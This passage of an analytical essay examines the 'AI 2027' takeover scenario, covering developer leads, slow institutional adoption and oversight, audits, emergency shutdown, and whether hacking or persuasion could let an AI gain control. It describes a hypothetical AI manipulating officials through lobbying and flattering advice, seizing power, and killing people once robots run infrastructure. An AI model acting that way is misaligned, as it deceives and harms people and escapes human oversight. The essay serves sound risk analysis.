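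The delay could grow. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself because they are dangerous and because it would rather use its computers for research. It releases only a smaller version to the public, four months after building the full one. Real companies have the same reasons to hold models back. But rivals have unreleased models too, so the gap between companies' internal models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their public ones, and outsiders can't tell which.

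Even if a short lead is harmless today, it may not be once research speeds up. If the second-best developer stayed seven weeks behind while research went 25 times as fast, the gap would equal more than three years of research at the ordinary pace.

### Slow adoption and slow response

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) considered what would happen if technology sped up tenfold and people did not. For the people making decisions, it would be like being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

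Formal procedures can be even slower than the people who follow them. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

This kind of slowness makes it harder for people to stop a dangerous AI, but also harder for the AI to gain power. An AI can't direct a country's army until officials connect it to the army's systems. Even in *AI 2027*, the US Defense Department adopts OpenBrain's models slowly in 2026 because of its purchasing rules. Software companies have adopted coding agents quickly, but Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose by only about 30%.

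In the bad ending, by contrast, the government hands over a great deal to AI within about a year. This is possible because officials who fear losing a war may drop rules they normally follow. But the ending depends on institutions adopting AI quickly while being slow to supervise it. Fear of a rival could cause both. An accident or a public scandal might have the opposite effect, as in the scenario's other ending.

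People can also respond to a model much faster than they can understand it, though noticing a problem and agreeing to act are slower. A government can cut the power to a data center without understanding the model running there, and in the scenario the White House and OpenBrain prepare an emergency shutdown system for this purpose.

Outsiders are not well placed to notice if an AI company gets well ahead, and governments might learn of it only when the company chose to tell them. Mother Jones reported that legal requirements for independent audits were developing only slowly, and that groups such as METR could examine a company only on terms the company set. Anthropic has said it will give six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said the public debate needed far more and far better evidence.

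### Whether a few skills would be enough

An AI might not need the whole sequence from language to engineering. If it were good enough at breaking into computers or persuading people, it could perhaps get others to supply whatever else it needed.

Cyberattacks are the more immediate concern, because software gives quick feedback and AI is already good at working with it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents. Most hospitals and electricity companies are probably no better protected. But defenders can also use AI to search their own systems for faults before anyone attacks.

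Even a successful attack might not be decisive. In *AI 2027*, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an enemy "blind and defenseless." But when the United States attacks DeepCent's computers in early 2027, it does no serious immediate damage, because China has isolated and protected its main data center.

Persuasion matters more to the scenario's outcome. The AI persuades people through ordinary lobbying, by giving good advice and by telling officials what many of them already believe about China. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues thought the story would still make sense if the AI were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. If so, the scenario requires people who already want to rely on the AI, but not superhuman persuasion.

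A few skills could also be enough to cause terrible harm but not to gain lasting control. Christiano told his audience in November that there was a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Whoever caused either event would still face other countries with their own armies and AI.

To stay in control without people's help, an AI would also need electricity, spare parts and new chips. In the scenario, it kills people only after robots can run the mines, factories and power plants. By then it has had to learn engineering and physical work, and to build machines that can do this work.
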